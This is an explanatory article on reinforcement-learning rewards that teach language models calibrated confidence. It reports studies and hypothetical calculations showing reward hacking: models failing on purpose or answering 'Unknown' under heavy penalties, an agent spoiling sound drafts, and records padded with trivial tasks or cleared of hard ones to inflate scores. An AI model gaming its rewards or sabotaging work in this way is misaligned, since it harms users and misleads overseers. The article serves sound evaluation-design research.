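Here "correct" is 1 or 0. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of source material. In two-thirds of the questions, at least one paragraph needed for the answer was missing, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence.

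| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA: correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA: combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Six unfamiliar tests: before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Six unfamiliar tests: correctness reward | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
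| Six unfamiliar tests: combined reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness failed 37% of the HotpotQA questions, and its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, as they would be if it always gave 100% confidence. Training with the combined reward removed nearly all of that calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Always stating the resulting model's overall accuracy would have given a Brier score of about 0.235. Measured against that baseline, the model's skill was a more modest 0.11 or so.

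On the unfamiliar tests, which cover facts, mathematics, science and common sense, the combined reward halved the original calibration error to 0.21, which is still large. A forecaster who knew only the model's accuracy on each test would have had an average score of 0.22 or better, so the model had little or no skill on these tests. Its AUROC of 0.68 suggests that it still ranked its answers fairly well and that its confidence levels mainly needed recalibrating.

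The model trained only for correctness looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, one of the six tests, because its confidence is always between 85% and 100% and it happened to get about 90% of those questions right.

Training on the combined reward helped much more than instructions did. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyze its doubts lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained on the combined reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. The combined reward helped less with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, where the error was 0.23, compared with 0.36 for the correctness reward.

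*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from a version of the cost-loss model by averaging over users who tolerate different risks. Suppose a user acts on an answer if its stated confidence exceeds a threshold t, gaining 1 − t if the answer is right and losing t if it is wrong. If the users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, users gain c − c²/2 on average from a right answer stated with confidence c, and lose c²/2 on average from a wrong one. In each case, this is half the combined reward. A company with one known cost-loss ratio might prefer to give more weight to thresholds near that ratio.

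*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on the reward to train models that consider a distribution of answers.

### Why the Brier score fails on its own

If the Brier penalty is the whole reward, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score. Damani and colleagues tried this reward on the model they had already trained to 63% accuracy. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy, Brier score and calibration error all fell to zero.

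The proof that honest forecasts earn the best expected score still holds, but it assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites an explicit statement of this assumption from 1956. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that without it, strictly proper scores can reward experts for manipulating outcomes. For example, a forecast of high inflation may lead people to spend early and so raise prices. A model has far more direct control over whether its own answer is wrong than a forecaster has over inflation.

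Adding the reward for correctness removes the incentive to fail. If the model has a chance s of being right and honestly states it, its expected Brier penalty is s(1 − s), so:

expected combined reward = s − s(1 − s) = s²

Deliberate failure scores 0, and s² is positive whenever the model has any chance of success. It also rises with s, so a better answer always raises the expected score.

### What happens with a heavier penalty

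Suppose a developer who cares a lot about calibration multiplies the Brier penalty by k:

expected reward = s − k × s(1 − s) = s × (1 − k(1 − s))

This is negative if s is below 1 − 1/k. With the penalty doubled (k = 2), the model gains by failing deliberately whenever its best chance of being right is below 50%. With k = 4, it gains whenever that chance is below 75%.

A logarithmic penalty has a similar effect. The expected reward becomes s + s ln s + (1 − s) ln(1 − s), which is negative below about 65%. (The formula uses natural logarithms. If the developer measured the penalty in bits, it would be 1.44 times as heavy and the limit would rise to 77%.)

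Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested these predictions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA questions from which they had removed two sources at random, which made some questions much harder. Its accuracy was:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
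| Correctness minus Brier | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The relative drop in accuracy was largest on the hard questions, as the formula predicts. Sample answers from the run with the doubled penalty show how this happened. The model gave nearly the same answer in all eight attempts at one question, with 60% or 70% confidence. On another question, it replied with "Unknown" or something similar all eight times, with 0% confidence.

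A model does not always learn to fail when the scoring rule gives it an incentive to. On one set of mathematics problems, the doubled Brier penalty and the logarithmic penalty both reduced accuracy to almost zero. On another set, the model kept its 32% accuracy on hard problems under the doubled Brier penalty, although failing should have earned a higher reward there. Damani and colleagues also got mixed results with the logarithmic penalty. The model gave an invalid answer nearly every time in a toy game with five options and very little evidence, but it kept an accuracy of 59.5% on HotpotQA.

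Whether answering "Unknown" is cheating is also debatable. Many users would prefer it to a guess when the necessary source is missing. If a wrong answer does a company as much harm as a right one does good, the company might want the model to give up when its chance of being right is below 50%. But the reward counted "Unknown" as a wrong answer, so the model would have received the same reward for an invented wrong answer. A developer who wants the model to abstain should make abstaining a separate option with its own reward.

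### Losses that the proof does not predict

With the original weights, trying in theory always earns a higher reward than not trying, but several teams found that accuracy still fell. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used the combined reward to train three small models that search for information before answering. Accuracy was lower than with ordinary training in eight of nine combinations of model and test. On one test, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%, while its calibration error improved from 0.53 to 0.09 and its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.94.

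Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking and attribute it to an overlap in the rewards. A right answer with 0% confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with 0% confidence. A model that has come to state 0% on hard questions therefore gains nothing from getting one right unless it also raises its confidence. Even an honest model has little incentive to try when its confidence is low. If it has a 10% chance of success and reports that, an attempt earns 0.01 on average, compared with 0.10 under the correctness reward.

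Reducing the Brier penalty to a third raises that 0.01 to 0.07, and in the experiment it brought accuracy back to 44.5%. The team's preferred reward gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong one at most 0, with separate weights for confidence in right and wrong answers. It reached 45.5% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.30. This reward is a constant multiple of the combined reward with a lighter Brier penalty if the two weights are equal, but if they differ, the model no longer maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true confidence.

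Tan and colleagues found a milder loss with Qwen3-4B. After training with the original combined reward, the model declined to answer 25% of hard questions, compared with 6% after training for correctness alone. Its accuracy on hard questions was 19% instead of 21%.

The method can also work for tasks with many steps. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* describes training a 7-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, by scoring its confidence at every step against the final outcome. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its task success did not drop. The agent learned to recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

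One reward in that study included a small bonus for confidences near the middle of the scale, to stop them from collapsing to 0% or 100%. The bonus makes the score improper. With its published weight, an agent that believes it has a 5% chance of success gets the highest expected reward by reporting 18%.

### An agent paid for accurate flags

Suppose a developer gives Agent B, the well-calibrated agent of the running example, 1 point for each sound draft minus a logarithmic penalty on its stated chance of error. Of the 80 tasks it flags, 62.5% have sound drafts, just below the 65% at which trying starts to pay. An honest attempt at a flagged task earns −0.04 on average, while spoiling the draft and reporting a 100% chance of error earns 0. If B learns to spoil all 80, its record changes as follows:

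| Per 1,000 tasks | Honest | Spoils the flagged drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with errors | 50 | 100 |
| Hits | 30 | 80 |
| False alarms | 50 | 0 |
| Misses | 20 | 20 |
| CSI | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Peirce | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Brier score | 0.038 | 0.020 |
| Brier skill score | 0.19 | 0.78 |

Every forecast score improves, although the agent has ruined 50 good drafts. The total in the cost-loss model stays the same because the agent still escalates 80 tasks and misses 20 errors. The damage shows up only in the number of sound drafts, which falls from 950 to 900.

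Under the doubled Brier penalty, B would gain nothing by spoiling drafts on this workload, because B's chance of success never falls below 50%. On the workload where 20% of tasks need correction, only about 26% of flagged drafts are sound, so spoiling them would raise the agent's expected reward. If the CSI were the whole reward, every sound draft that the agent spoiled and flagged would add a hit.

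This example is a calculation, and none of these studies reports an agent that sabotaged a refund or a file. The failures they report were wrong, empty or evasive answers to questions.

### Padding the record with easy cases

An agent can also improve its scores through its choice of tasks. Suppose B adds 9,000 trivial tasks, such as looking up an order number, makes no errors on them and states a 0% chance of error each time:

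| | Original 1,000 tasks | With 9,000 trivial tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | 93.0 | 99.3 |
| Brier score | 0.038 | 0.0038 |
| Brier skill score | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| CSI | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier score falls tenfold because the same total error is averaged over ten times as many tasks. Even Agent C, whose probabilities are exaggerated, would score 0.006 on the padded record, far better than B on the original one.

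Padding raises the skill score much less, because the easy tasks also improve the reference forecast's score. The skill score still rises a little because the reference forecast is 0.5% for every task, trivial or not. B's skill score cannot exceed 0.234, however many trivial tasks B adds. The AUROC can get arbitrarily close to 1, because every error ranks above every trivial task. The CSI does not change, because it ignores correct negatives.

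Avoiding hard cases works in the same way. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster with a Brier score of p(1 − p) should skip every question whose true probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. B's score is 0.038, so it should skip any task with a chance of error between 4% and 96%. A forecast between 20% and 80% would worsen B's average whatever the outcome. All 80 of B's flags, at 37.5%, fall in that range, so an agent free to decline tasks would score best by declining exactly those where a warning is most useful.

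The models in these training studies could not choose their questions, so the studies provide no evidence about whether a trained agent would learn to do this.

### Calibration without knowledge

Agent A, which always forecasts a 5% chance of error, is perfectly calibrated because it knows the base rate. But Foster and Vohra (1998) prove in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather, not even how often it rains, can become calibrated on any sequence of days by choosing some forecasts at random.

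Forecasting can be treated as a game against Nature. If the forecaster cannot randomize, Nature can make it rain after every forecast below 50% and stay dry after every forecast of 50% or higher. The forecasts below 50% are then always too low, and the rest are always too high.

A simple version of the randomizing method uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and records how far the number of rainy days after each forecast differs from the number it implied. Suppose there have been two more rainy days than implied after 40% forecasts, and three fewer after 50% forecasts. The forecaster now says 40% with probability 3/5 and 50% with probability 2/5. Rain would worsen the 40% record if the forecaster said 40%, but improve the 50% record if they said 50%. A dry day would do the opposite. With these probabilities, the two effects nearly cancel on average, whether or not it rains.

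The forecaster can always find such a pair of neighboring forecasts, or one forecast whose record is exactly right, because rain cannot be too rare after 0% forecasts or too common after 100% forecasts. Over a long period, the calibration error shrinks to about the spacing between the forecasts or less. This holds even if an adversary who knows the method chooses the weather, as long as the adversary doesn't know the day's random choice.

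Adding more calibration tests does not solve the problem. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster can pass a countably infinite set of them at once, including every test a computer could run. However, no computer could carry out the forecasting method this requires.

A good proper score is harder to get this way because proper scores also reward resolution, the ability to tell cases apart. If every task has a 5% chance of error and nothing the agent can see distinguishes the bad ones, no method, random or not, can be expected to beat Agent A's Brier score of 0.0475. An agent that can't tell cases apart can therefore have a calibration error near zero but no skill.

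Resolution does not protect against an agent that causes the events it predicts. When B spoiled its flagged drafts, its resolution rose from 0.009 to 0.070, because it could predict 80 of its 100 errors with certainty.

None of these training studies reports a model that learned Foster and Vohra's method, but Damani and colleagues observed good calibration with almost no resolution. They applied the Brier reward to the correctness-trained model's analysis and confidence, but not to its answer. On HotpotQA, the resulting model's calibration error was 0.08, but its AUROC was 0.53 and its Brier score was 0.24, about the same as for a constant forecast.

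### Defenses and their limits

To guard against padding and avoidance, the evaluator should choose the tasks and define the event before the agent starts, and score every assigned task, including those the agent hands over. These steps don't prevent spoiled work. The evaluator could also still pick an easy set of tasks, so a report should state the base rate and the mix of tasks.

Scoring an agent on cases it has not trained on shows whether its confidences are still accurate on new work. If the evaluator also withholds the outcomes until all the forecasts are in, the agent cannot balance its records as Foster and Vohra's forecaster does. But new cases do not expose deliberate failure. Tan and colleagues measured accuracy on test questions, and the models gave up on those too.

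The best check for deliberate failure is to report task success separately from forecast quality. Tan and colleagues' results for Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on hard questions show why:

| Reward | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier | 21% | 0.72 | 0.150 | 0.10 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 7% | 0.96 | 0.052 | 0.16 |

Anyone who read only the last three columns would choose the second model, which declined to answer about two-thirds of the questions. Low accuracy alone could mean that the questions were hard, so the evaluator also needs a comparison, such as the same model trained only for correctness. The comparison should cover each level of difficulty, because Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy can rise during training while the model gives up on some questions.

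A developer can also keep the confidence reward from influencing the answer by rewarding the reasoning only for correctness and the stated confidence only for calibration, as Ma and colleagues do. On five mathematics tests, their version of Qwen3-8B was as accurate as one trained for correctness alone and beat one trained on the combined reward by 4.3%. Training reduced its calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128. The reasoning and the stated confidence still depend on the same weights, so training one could affect the other.

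A separate model that only forecasts cannot make the work worse. Damani and colleagues trained one to judge the answers of their correctness-trained model. It was almost as well calibrated as the combined-reward model, with calibration errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the unfamiliar tests. However, training and running a second large model is expensive, and its AUROC on the unfamiliar tests was only 0.58, compared with 0.68 for the model that judged its own answers.
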